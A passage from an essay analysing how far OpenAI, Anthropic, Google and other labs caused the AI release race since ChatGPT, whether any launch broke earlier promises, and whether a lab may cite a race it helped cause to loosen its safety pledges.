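Many real cases will probably fall between these two. The lab will not have wanted its rivals to be careless, but it will have had good reason to expect them to hurry. A lab could address such cases in advance by promising not to invoke its clause whenever its own releases had contributed substantially to a rival's conduct. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clauses described here include no such limit.

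## How far did ChatGPT and other launches cause the race?

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made its rivals hurry, but the labs had been competing for years by then. The launch probably brought a public race forward by a few months to two years and made it fiercer. Other labs have since done a lot to raise the pace, so OpenAI accounts for a smaller share of the pressure today than it did in 2023.

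### Four months of launches

OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," the company's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000 (account reproduced in Willison, 2023), but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

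ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI's customers were already using in their own products without causing much alarm. The public's enthusiasm probably frightened rivals more than the technology did.

Google's managers declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams onto AI. Several other companies acted within the same few months. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that, at a 2025 conference, Pichai confirmed the internal pressure at Google.

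| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a $10 billion deal with OpenAI |
| 6 February | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft and OpenAI present a new version of the Bing search engine |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 16 March | The Chinese search company Baidu presents its chatbot, Ernie Bot |
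| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public |

These events took 111 days, which is very little time to build a large model and a product around it from scratch. Google based Bard on LaMDA, a language model it had announced in 2021, and Anthropic had trained the first Claude in early 2022. The quick response suggests that ChatGPT affected when companies released their chatbots, but that they had already built much of what they released.

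Google's haste was costly. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) reports that the company's market value fell by more than $100 billion after Bard made a factual error in a promotional video. Bove quotes an analyst who said investors were now worried about Google's AI efforts. Google had been slow to release a chatbot because it feared embarrassment, and now it also had to worry about looking slow.

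Microsoft was openly trying to provoke Google. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He later called his challenge "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Bing had about 3% of the search market and Google about 93%, so Microsoft had little to lose from competing with it. Before the $10 billion deal, Microsoft had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI since 2019. ChatGPT's success presumably helped justify the larger sum, although the companies may well have started negotiating before the launch.

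Quartz (2025) wrote that OpenAI had "accidentally started an arms race". That seems fair for November 2022, when OpenAI's staff badly underestimated ChatGPT's appeal. The law of force majeure is fairly lenient towards a state that contributed unwittingly to its own difficulty, and OpenAI could ask for similar leniency over that launch. It has a weaker case for the Bing launch ten weeks later. By then Google's reaction was widely known, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the product with Nadella.

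Chinese companies reacted quickly too. By early March 2023, virtually every major Chinese technology company wanted its own chatbot, according to CNAS's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023). China's leader, Xi Jinping, had treated AI as a strategic priority since at least 2017, according to the same article, so ChatGPT seems to have changed what the companies built more than what the government wanted. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought some of the companies' announcements were hype that would soon fade.

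Google also merged its two AI units, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. *DeepMind往事* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese retrospective on DeepMind, describes the merger as forced on Google by ChatGPT. Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he stepped down in another reorganisation (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Fortune). A merger is better evidence of a lasting effect than a rushed chatbot, because it changes how a company does research for years.

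### The race before 2022

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to be the first to build very powerful AI.

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI for a similar reason. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" after looking into the gaps between Google and Microsoft in training models (quoted in Quartz). Nadella copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this" (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Confino (2024) describes the email as the start of Microsoft's AI investment. The email is unusually good evidence because Scott wrote it more than three years before ChatGPT, when nobody had much reason to argue about who had started a race. It became public only through an antitrust case against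 Google.

Researchers at OpenAI also expected a race. Their 2019 paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, predicted that AI companies would "likely engage in a technological race". It argued that they would then invest less in responsible development, because speed is worth more to a company with rivals. OpenAI may not have foreseen ChatGPT's popularity, but three years before the launch its researchers had described the likely consequences of a race.

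Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI went from its first GPT model to GPT-3, which had over a thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and took roughly ten thousand times as much computing power to train. Google also described a chatbot in January 2020, announced another, LaMDA, the next year and produced a second version of LaMDA in 2022. In June 2022 one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, attracted worldwide attention by claiming that LaMDA was sentient, when most people had no way to try it.

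There was already a race to build more capable models, and ChatGPT added a race to release them to the public. Before ChatGPT, a company could do well in AI research without a chatbot on the market, as Google did. Afterwards, investors and journalists judged Google by its chatbot.

Pichai has played down how much changed. When an interviewer asked him in 2023 about Nadella's taunt, OnMSFT quotes him as answering that "There's always been competition" and mentioning the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. But he also said he had been thinking about how to bring generative AI to search "around the end of last year", when ChatGPT came out.

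### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. It trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but did not release it to the public, and later said it had wanted to do safety research instead.

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report from October 2023, examines how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It recommends *costly signals*, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it does not follow through. One type is an instalment cost, which the sender bears over time. The report's example is Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude, because the company gave up possible revenue for as long as Claude stayed private.

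The report judges OpenAI much less favorably. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a *system card*, a long document about the model's risks. *Decoding Intentions* argues that this signal had little effect because ChatGPT had already created a sense of urgency at other companies. Google, for example, had set up a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. The report says that Anthropic, by waiting, had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT "appeared to spur".

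The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes how the report led to a dispute between Altman and Helen Toner, one of its authors, who was also on OpenAI's board. Toner said in an interview, covered in the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, that the board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, so her seat on the board does not make the report inside testimony about the launch. The green lane example is still useful because it concerns safety reviews. A rival that shortens its reviews has probably become less careful, which an earlier launch alone would not show.

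In June 2026 Reuters published a different account of why ChatGPT appeared when it did. Four unnamed people told the agency that OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and he told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the instruction as "We got to ship this in two weeks", according to Inside Retail's version of the report.

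If this account is right, Anthropic sped up the race without releasing anything. The difference was about three and a half months, from the end of November to the middle of March. OpenAI could say it was only responding to a competitor, but Anthropic had a working product and was choosing not to launch it. Altman may not have known that, and a lab that keeps its plans secret can't easily reassure anyone. Still, Altman made the decision to hurry, and it would be harsh to count a rumour about an unreleased product as a substantial contribution by Anthropic.

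The sources were anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier. But Brockman's lack of enthusiasm fits the account reasonably well, because a company that thinks little of its own product needs an outside reason to rush it.

### Would someone else have launched?

Labs often defend their part in the race by arguing that someone else would soon have done the same thing. There is some direct evidence for this in ChatGPT's case. Pichai has said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

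Pichai had reason to say this, since it makes Google look less like a company that missed an opportunity. In the same interview he admitted that the chatbot still had many problems and that people would not have accepted one like it from Google, which had more reputation to lose. Google then took nearly four months to release Bard, even in an emergency and with the public already used to chatbots that made mistakes. Without that pressure it would probably have taken longer.

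Pichai also said ChatGPT had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted". If he meant that the public would now put up with an imperfect chatbot, OpenAI had made it less risky for Google to release one. In that case, Google's eventual launch is poor evidence of what it would have done without ChatGPT.

Anthropic's position depended even more on OpenAI's. According to *Decoding Intentions*, Anthropic was waiting until another company released something similar. We therefore can't assume it would have gone first if OpenAI hadn't, though it might have done so eventually if it had tired of waiting or run out of money. Baidu presented Ernie Bot after ChatGPT had made chatbots popular, so that launch is also weak evidence that another company would have started the race.

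The best evidence that a chatbot was coming anyway is OpenAI's own idea of launching one in March 2023. It shows that the November launch made a difference of only a few months, but not that someone else would have started the race. To measure OpenAI's share in causing the race, we have to imagine that it launched nothing at all, in November or March.

Even then, a public chatbot would probably have appeared before long, because only one company had to release one. If three other companies each had a 30% chance of launching in any given year, the chance that none would launch that year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The chance of at least one launch is therefore about 66% in one year and 88% over two. The 30% figure is invented, but the example shows how a launch can be likely even when each company is cautious.

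The calculation treats the companies' decisions as independent, which they were not. Google and Anthropic both had reasons to hold back for as long as nobody else launched. If companies hold back because others do, the wait could be much longer than calculated. A different chatbot might also have caused less excitement. GPT-3.5 had been available to developers without setting off a race, and a more guarded product from Google might not have reached a million people in five days.

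OpenAI seems to have started the public race a few months to two years earlier than it would otherwise have begun. The lower estimate depends on Pichai's account being accurate, and the upper one on Google and Anthropic staying cautious. A much longer delay seems unlikely because so many people already knew how to build these systems.

### What the other labs contributed

While at OpenAI, Anthropic's founders had a large part in the work that led to ChatGPT. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders published research on *scaling laws*, which describe how language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Tom Brown, another co-founder, was the first author of the paper on GPT-3. The group left to start Anthropic a few months after that paper appeared.

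Critics in the AI safety community argue that this work gave every competitor a method to copy, and that without it a product like ChatGPT would have arrived years later. They point out that Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but that OpenAI was quicker to build very large models with it.

Defenders of the founders reply that other companies would have scaled up language models anyway, since the method was simple and the results improved steadily. They also argue that a careful group that gets ahead has time to make its models safe before anyone else catches up. They say a delay would only have let cheaper chips accumulate, leading to a sudden jump in progress later. Some add that if people who worry about the risks refuse to work on the most capable models, that work will be left to people who worry less.

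The argument about getting ahead looks weakest in hindsight, because it depended on OpenAI holding its models back while others worked on safety, and OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. The argument about other companies is more convincing, but mainly for the long run. It's plausible that somebody else would have built a model like GPT-3 by 2022 or 2023, but less plausible that the founders' work had no effect on the timing.

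It isn't obvious whose contribution this was. OpenAI employed the researchers and published the results, so legally the work would count as OpenAI's. But the same people later ran Anthropic and wrote its pledges, which matters when judging their character. When Amodei says that competition has become dangerous, listeners may reasonably remember that he and his colleagues wrote the papers. That is a reason to expect more of them, but it doesn't show that Anthropic as a company caused the race.

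Google began contributing to the race before anyone else. It invented the transformer and bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders and Microsoft both acted partly out of fear of Google. Its responsibility is odd because it frightened competitors by being good at research and was slower than they were to release products.

Meta contributed in a different way, by letting anyone download its Llama models. Quartz noted in 2025 that these models powered countless startups. Meta released the first of them in February 2023, after the race had begun, but they allowed companies to compete without paying to train a model from scratch. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher warned that "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", because others could copy and improve AI models. A lab that expects to lose its lead this way has a reason to release its next model quickly.

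Chinese labs were mostly followers until January 2025, when DeepSeek released models that matched OpenAI's performance and claimed it had trained one for under $6 million. Even if the real cost was higher, American labs faced pressure on price as well as quality.

In 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot, released Kimi K3. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on a widely used ranking, and Google also introduced new models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), some commentators suspect that American labs hold back finished models to release after a rival's launch, but no public evidence confirms this. Training a leading model takes longer than a few days, so Kimi K3 could have changed when Anthropic released Opus 5, but not its decision to build it. A lab that says a rival's launch forced it to act may therefore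 be describing a change in its release schedule.

### Who sets the pace now?

On 1 December 2025, just over three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own. Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier, to strong reviews. According to Goldman, Altman told staff that this was a "critical time for ChatGPT", postponed other projects such as advertising, and promised a new reasoning model within a week. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* mentions an earlier "code orange" in October.

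OpenAI caused some of this pressure itself. Its 2022 launch of ChatGPT pushed Google to reorganise its research and treat chatbots as urgent, and Google then overtook OpenAI. But Google made its own decisions over those three years, and it had its own chips, researchers and billions of users. It would probably have been a dangerous competitor by 2025 anyway. Techzine's *The tables have turned* (2025) adds that OpenAI seemed to have counted on customers staying, when they could often switch models easily. That vulnerability had little to do with who launched first.

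Anthropic and OpenAI have also pushed each other along. Reuters reported that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's success with them. About a year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI put more resources into its own coding product, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that whenever one of the two releases something, the other can be expected to follow soon. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls their contest the most pivotal in the industry and argues that the two companies set the pace.

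Records from autumn 2026 suggest that Google belongs in that group. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place on the firm's index in late October, when only selected users could try it.

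Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this release added roughly four months' worth of progress. Just over a week later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had roughly caught up.

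By these measures, Google was releasing models remarkably fast, Anthropic had raised the record, and OpenAI was matching it within days. Each company was putting pressure on the others as well as responding to it. When Jared Kaplan complained about competitors in February, he could still present Anthropic as the company under pressure, but by November its rivals could have made the same complaint about Anthropic.

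### Existence, timing and severity

Each lab contributed differently to the race's existence, timing and severity. The entries below are judgments, some based on limited evidence.

| Company | Existence | Timing | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Started the public race, but another company probably would have done so | Large share | Large in 2022 and 2023, and still substantial |
| Microsoft | Small share | Some share, through its funding of OpenAI from 2019 | Substantial in early 2023 |
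| Google | Large share in the research race | Little share, because it held its chatbots back | Substantial, especially since late 2025 |
| Anthropic | Little as a company, more through its founders' earlier work | Possibly a few months, through a rumour | Substantial, especially since late 2025 |
| Meta | Little | Little | Some share, through downloadable models |
| Chinese labs | Little | Little | Growing share since January 2025 |

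OpenAI has a fairly good defence against the claim that the race exists because of ChatGPT. A public race would probably have begun anyway, because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were already competing in research and at least three companies had working chatbots. The launch therefore probably fails the but-for test. But it easily passes the NESS test, because it was a necessary part of the sequence that actually started the public race, even if others might have started one later.

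The case against OpenAI is stronger on timing. It went first while Google and Anthropic were holding back, and it hurried even though no competitor had launched a rival product. A few months may have mattered more here than in ordinary business, because companies used the time to build products and commit billions of dollars before detailed safety policies existed, let alone laws. The head start still matters only if those early investments have kept AI progress ahead of where it would otherwise be, which is very hard to measure.

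Severity is the most important of these questions for the pledges that labs have loosened. ChatGPT was already about a year old when Anthropic made its pledge to pause and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, so neither company can treat the race that ChatGPT set off as a new circumstance. They can only rely on what has happened since, mainly the rise in pace, which both have helped cause. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is a good answer to the charge that it started the public race, but it helps Anthropic less with the loosened pledge, because the company made that pledge after the race had begun and has helped speed the race up.

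## Did any launch break a promise the lab had already made?

No lab clearly broke an earlier promise by launching a product. OpenAI wrote about the dangers of a race but never promised not to start one, and Anthropic's published statements about holding back were loosely worded. The strongest case for a breach depends on private conversations, which left several people believing that Anthropic would not release the most capable model on the market.

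Under the breach test in treaty law, a launch counts against a lab only if it broke an obligation the lab already owed to the people who later received the safety pledge. A breach is clear if a written commitment plainly ruled out the launch, and arguable if a reasonable person could read or remember the commitment that way. Any other launch is lawful competition, even if it was unwise.

### A concern and a conditional promise

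In 2018, OpenAI published a Charter of principles it would "commit to". The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

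In the first sentence, OpenAI only states a concern, which doesn't commit it to avoiding what it is worried about. The promise comes in the next sentence, which begins with "therefore", so OpenAI apparently meant it as the answer to that concern. The promise covers the last stretch of a race already under way, but not how the race begins.

OpenAI arguably had a wider duty. It committed itself to all the principles on the list, and it would be odd to commit to a principle about the danger of racing and then bring that danger closer. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also described the promise a little more broadly in February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT. It described a clause about helping other organisations "instead of racing with them", though still only in late-stage development.

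Another principle in the Charter makes this wider reading hard to accept. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because safety advocacy would not be enough. That did not require it to release a public chatbot, but a company that says it must stay at the cutting edge has hardly promised to avoid competition. The International Court of Justice's warning that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist applies here too.

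The promise also has a gap, because it applies only if the other project is likely to succeed "before we do". If a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI was well behind, OpenAI would have to stop competing and help. But if OpenAI sped up enough to become the likely winner, the promise would not apply, so a lab that wanted to avoid stopping would have a reason to race harder.

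In November 2022 no lab was close to AGI in this sense, so launching ChatGPT did not break the promise, though it was less consistent with the promise's spirit. If the anonymous accounts of the launch are right, Altman hurried to get ahead of Anthropic because he had heard it was working on a chatbot. Anthropic was probably the rival that best matched the Charter's description of a safety-conscious project. Still, the Charter left OpenAI free to compete over chatbots, since they aren't AGI.

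OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that left out the promise to step aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The old Charter was still on the company's website in June. Dropping the promise may itself have loosened OpenAI's commitments, but it doesn't affect whether a launch in 2022 broke it.

### What the board knew about ChatGPT

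Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said in 2024 that the directors learned about it from Twitter. She repeated this in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she added that she was used to the board not being informed about things.

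Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. But her testimony matches what Toner had said publicly two years earlier.

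OpenAI has disputed the importance of this account more than its accuracy. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Taylor and a fellow director, Lawrence Summers, later said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also cited a law firm's review, which found that the old board had not removed Altman in 2023 over product safety or the pace of development. Toner had written much the same when she left the board, saying that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023).

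A chief executive who doesn't tell his board about a launch may be failing in his duties to the board, but that is different from breaking a promise to the public. The Charter doesn't require the board to approve products. Telling the board would probably have made little difference to the race, because the company expected so little from ChatGPT that an informed board would very likely have let the launch go ahead.

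The account does count against OpenAI in another way. The nonprofit's directors were the people best placed to ask whether a product might cause the race the Charter warned about. If they learned of the launch from Twitter, OpenAI can't say that they considered the risk and judged it acceptable.

### The founding commitments in court

OpenAI made its earliest commitments when it began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders agreed that its technology should benefit the public, that it would seek to make the technology open source, that nobody would run the organisation for private gain, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". But FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that they started OpenAI after concluding that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. These commitments are hard to read as a promise not to compete,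 since the organisation's purpose was to rival Google.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and sued it in 2024. He claimed that his gifts had created a *charitable trust*, which arises when someone gives property that the recipient must use for a specific charitable purpose. A gift for medical research can create one, but a gift for a hospital's general needs does not. Musk said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source.

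The evidence about the nonprofit term was mixed. In September 2017 Musk told his co-founders he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That November Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose. Altman testified, according to The Mendocino Voice, that the founders never promised Musk they would not set up a for-profit subsidiary.

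In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case in California, refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company because she thought whether a trust existed was "a toss-up" (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In January 2026 she held that Musk could sue as a donor, and that a jury should hear the conflicting evidence about his terms.

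After a three-week trial, the jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that it found he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day. The jurors decided only the questions about the time limit, not whether a trust existed, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped. Musk said he would appeal, though Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted by Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks appeals over time limits very rarely succeed.

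Neither this verdict nor Musk's evidence settles whether OpenAI kept its founding commitments. Even a win for Musk would not have settled whether racing broke a promise, because neither of his two terms restricted competition. His lawyer came a little closer to that question in his closing argument, when he accused OpenAI's leaders of failing to put safety first (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). A launch could break a promise to put safety first if it was rushed, but not merely because it alarmed rivals.

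OpenAI's founding commitments are indirectly connected to the race. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it and to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit and setting up the for-profit arm broke that promise, then breaking it helped OpenAI pay for the models behind ChatGPT. As a pure charity, OpenAI might not have been able to afford them by 2022.

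At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the restructuring was necessary for the expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Competition with Google is a weak example of changed circumstances, because the founders had started OpenAI with Google in mind. The cost of building AGI is a better one. By 2017 the founders had become increasingly worried that AGI would need more capital than they could raise from donors, and OpenAI had not yet done much to drive that cost up.

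### What Anthropic wrote about the frontier

On 8 March 2023, six days before it released Claude, Anthropic published an essay on its strategy, *Core views on AI safety*. The company said it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", and gave its decision to hold Claude back in 2022 as an example.

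Anthropic was describing its practice on publishing research, and it gave its wish not to speed up AI as the reason. Critics sometimes treat that wish as a promise. The word "generally" also allowed exceptions to the practice. Releasing a powerful model is closer to a demonstration than to a publication, and Anthropic promised only to be thoughtful about demonstrations, which is compatible with almost any decision.

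Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic said more strongly that it must "make every effort to avoid" a situation in which research done for safety accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies. It immediately added that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, and it called the choice between these dangers a balancing act. A critic could fairly argue that releasing ever more capable models creates the situation Anthropic said it must avoid, since each release pushes rivals to deploy something better. But Anthropic could hardly break a commitment to balance the two dangers without ignoring one of them altogether.

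Anthropic also wrote that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was now "smaller". Claude therefore seems to have still been somewhat ahead of what the public could use. If so, Anthropic was not following a rule of staying behind its competitors even in March 2023. One reader noticed this in the online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. An Anthropic employee had recently told that reader that the company wanted to be near the front but "not at the actual front", to avoid accelerating the race.

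One reason not to treat the essay as a set of commitments is that Anthropic said in it that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" in the near future. Under these, it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. Anthropic made those commitments six months later in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. They depended on Anthropic's own safeguards and did not require it to wait for a rival to release an equally capable model first.

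### The dispute over Claude 3

The argument about Anthropic's promises became public after the company released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented the largest version, Opus, as an advance on the frontier. This surprised some people who had followed or funded Anthropic, because they thought it had ruled out advancing the frontier.

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, understood Anthropic to have an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. He said so in a post that has since disappeared. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled coming away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would release only "second-best" ones and wait for another company to go first. A critic of Anthropic has reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the collapsed crypto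 exchange FTX, formed the same impression.

Some Anthropic employees have disagreed, telling a critic that the company never made such a commitment explicitly, although it may have been a rough priority for a while. Another employee, who had tried to understand the strategy before joining, never got the impression that Anthropic would stay behind the state of the art. This employee remembered the company planning to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities where that helped its safety work.

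No written promise has emerged, so we have to judge from recollections. They carry some weight because several people independently formed much the same belief, and because the employee's remark about staying off "the actual front" apparently dates from Claude's first release, a year before anyone had a reason to argue about Claude 3. A single listener could easily have misunderstood Amodei, but it's less likely that they all invented the same policy.

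Anthropic's behaviour before 2024 is weak evidence that it had a policy of releasing only second-best models. Claude 2 was less capable than GPT-4, but that fits equally well with a company that was trying to catch up and hadn't managed it yet.

Amodei may also have described a plan that his listeners heard as a promise. Suppose a restaurant owner tells a friend that she doesn't intend to open on Sundays. She can change her mind without wronging him. If she says it to a neighbour who hates noise, to persuade him to lend her money, he has a much better claim that she promised. Moskovitz was an investor, so his case may be closer to the neighbour's, but that depends on what Amodei said and whether Amodei knew it mattered to Moskovitz's decision. Even if it was only a plan, a company that knew its backers had relied on it should have told them when the plan changed.

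The timing supports the critics, because Claude 3 came after both the alleged assurances and the pledge to pause, and before Anthropic loosened the pledge in February 2026. But treaty law disregards a breach of an obligation that the state owed only to parties outside the treaty. Anthropic addressed its pledge to pause to the public, while a promise to a few investors was owed only to them, and they could have released Anthropic from it without asking anyone else. For the breach test to apply, critics would have to show that the company gave the public the same assurance, and the published essay doesn't go that far.

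### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft do not appear to have made a comparable promise. Google's 2018 principles restricted what it would use AI for, such as weapons, but not how fast it would develop AI. Under the breach test, the launches of Bard, the later Gemini models and Microsoft's new Bing were therefore ordinary competition, even if the Bing launch was provocative.

Microsoft may have contributed to a breach by OpenAI. In March 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, saw OpenAI's plans for a commercial venture and asked colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so it could become closed and for-profit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Musk go to trial on the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's duties, but the jury never decided that claim.

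### Grading the launches

| Lab | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lawful competition for ChatGPT itself, arguable breach for the for-profit funding behind it | The Charter did not prohibit starting a race, and no court has decided whether OpenAI promised to remain a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Arguable breach for Claude 3 | Its written statements allowed the release, but several people recall private assurances against it |
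| Google | Lawful competition | No apparent promise about the pace of development |
| Microsoft | Lawful competition | No apparent promise of its own, and no ruling on whether it aided a breach by OpenAI |

Anthropic's grade is the most likely to change. An email or fundraising document recording what Amodei told investors could turn the arguable breach into a clear one, or show that he had only described a plan. If Musk's appeal succeeds, a court might decide what OpenAI's founders promised about its structure, but that decision would probably still not establish that launching ChatGPT broke a promise.

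## Should the bar hold if keeping the pledge could make the world less safe?

A lab that helped cause the race should not be able to use the race as an excuse for breaking a pledge. But it shouldn't have to keep the pledge if doing so would now put other people in danger. A lab that loosens its pledge for that reason still has an obligation to the people who relied on the pledge. Anthropic began to meet this obligation in 2026, mostly through voluntary steps that it can still reverse.

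### What the bar protects

Incentives justify the bar better than the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong, which covers little of what the labs have done because a lawful product launch isn't a wrong. Suppose a launch would earn a lab $5 billion but make its rivals speed up so much that keeping its safety pledge would cost the lab $6 billion. If the faster pace releases the lab from its pledge, it gains $5 billion by launching. If it has to keep the pledge anyway, it loses $1 billion, so it has a reason to hold back. The bar does some good even if the lab isn't scheming and is only inclined to overlook harm to others.

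The bar also protects people who relied on the promise. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. An engineer might have turned down an extra $200,000 a year from a rival because Anthropic had promised to pause. She would lose a lot if Anthropic dropped the promise, though she did nothing to speed up the race. If somebody has to bear that loss, it should be the lab. But the lab could compensate her without keeping the promise.

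None of this settles what to do when keeping a promise would hurt someone else. Suppose a man has promised to drive a friend to the airport, and on the way to collect her he carelessly knocks down a cyclist. Although the emergency is his fault and his friend will miss her flight, he ought to take the cyclist to hospital and pay for the missed flight.

### The kidnapper's argument

In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), the philosopher G. A. Cohen explains what is wrong with relying on a fact of your own making. He considers an argument for paying a kidnapper: children should be with their parents, and this kidnapper will not return the child unless the parents pay, so the parents should pay. A police officer could offer that argument in good faith, and it is often right.

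Now the kidnapper makes the same argument to the parents: "Children should be with their parents, and I won't return yours unless you pay, so you should pay me." The premises are still true and the conclusion still follows. But he should be ashamed to make the argument, because he makes the second premise true.

Cohen's real target was a 1988 tax cut by Nigel Lawson, the British chancellor, who lowered the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Supporters of such cuts argued that talented people would produce more and that the poor would benefit. Cohen imagined a rich person making this argument to a poor one, who could ask why the rich would work less hard if the rate went back up.

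Cohen turned the idea into an *interpersonal test*. An argument for a policy passes if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other. It fails if a particular speaker can't answer a demand for justification that someone else would not face. Cohen applied the test to anyone who "makes, or helps to make" a premise true, so it covers a lab that only helped cause the race.

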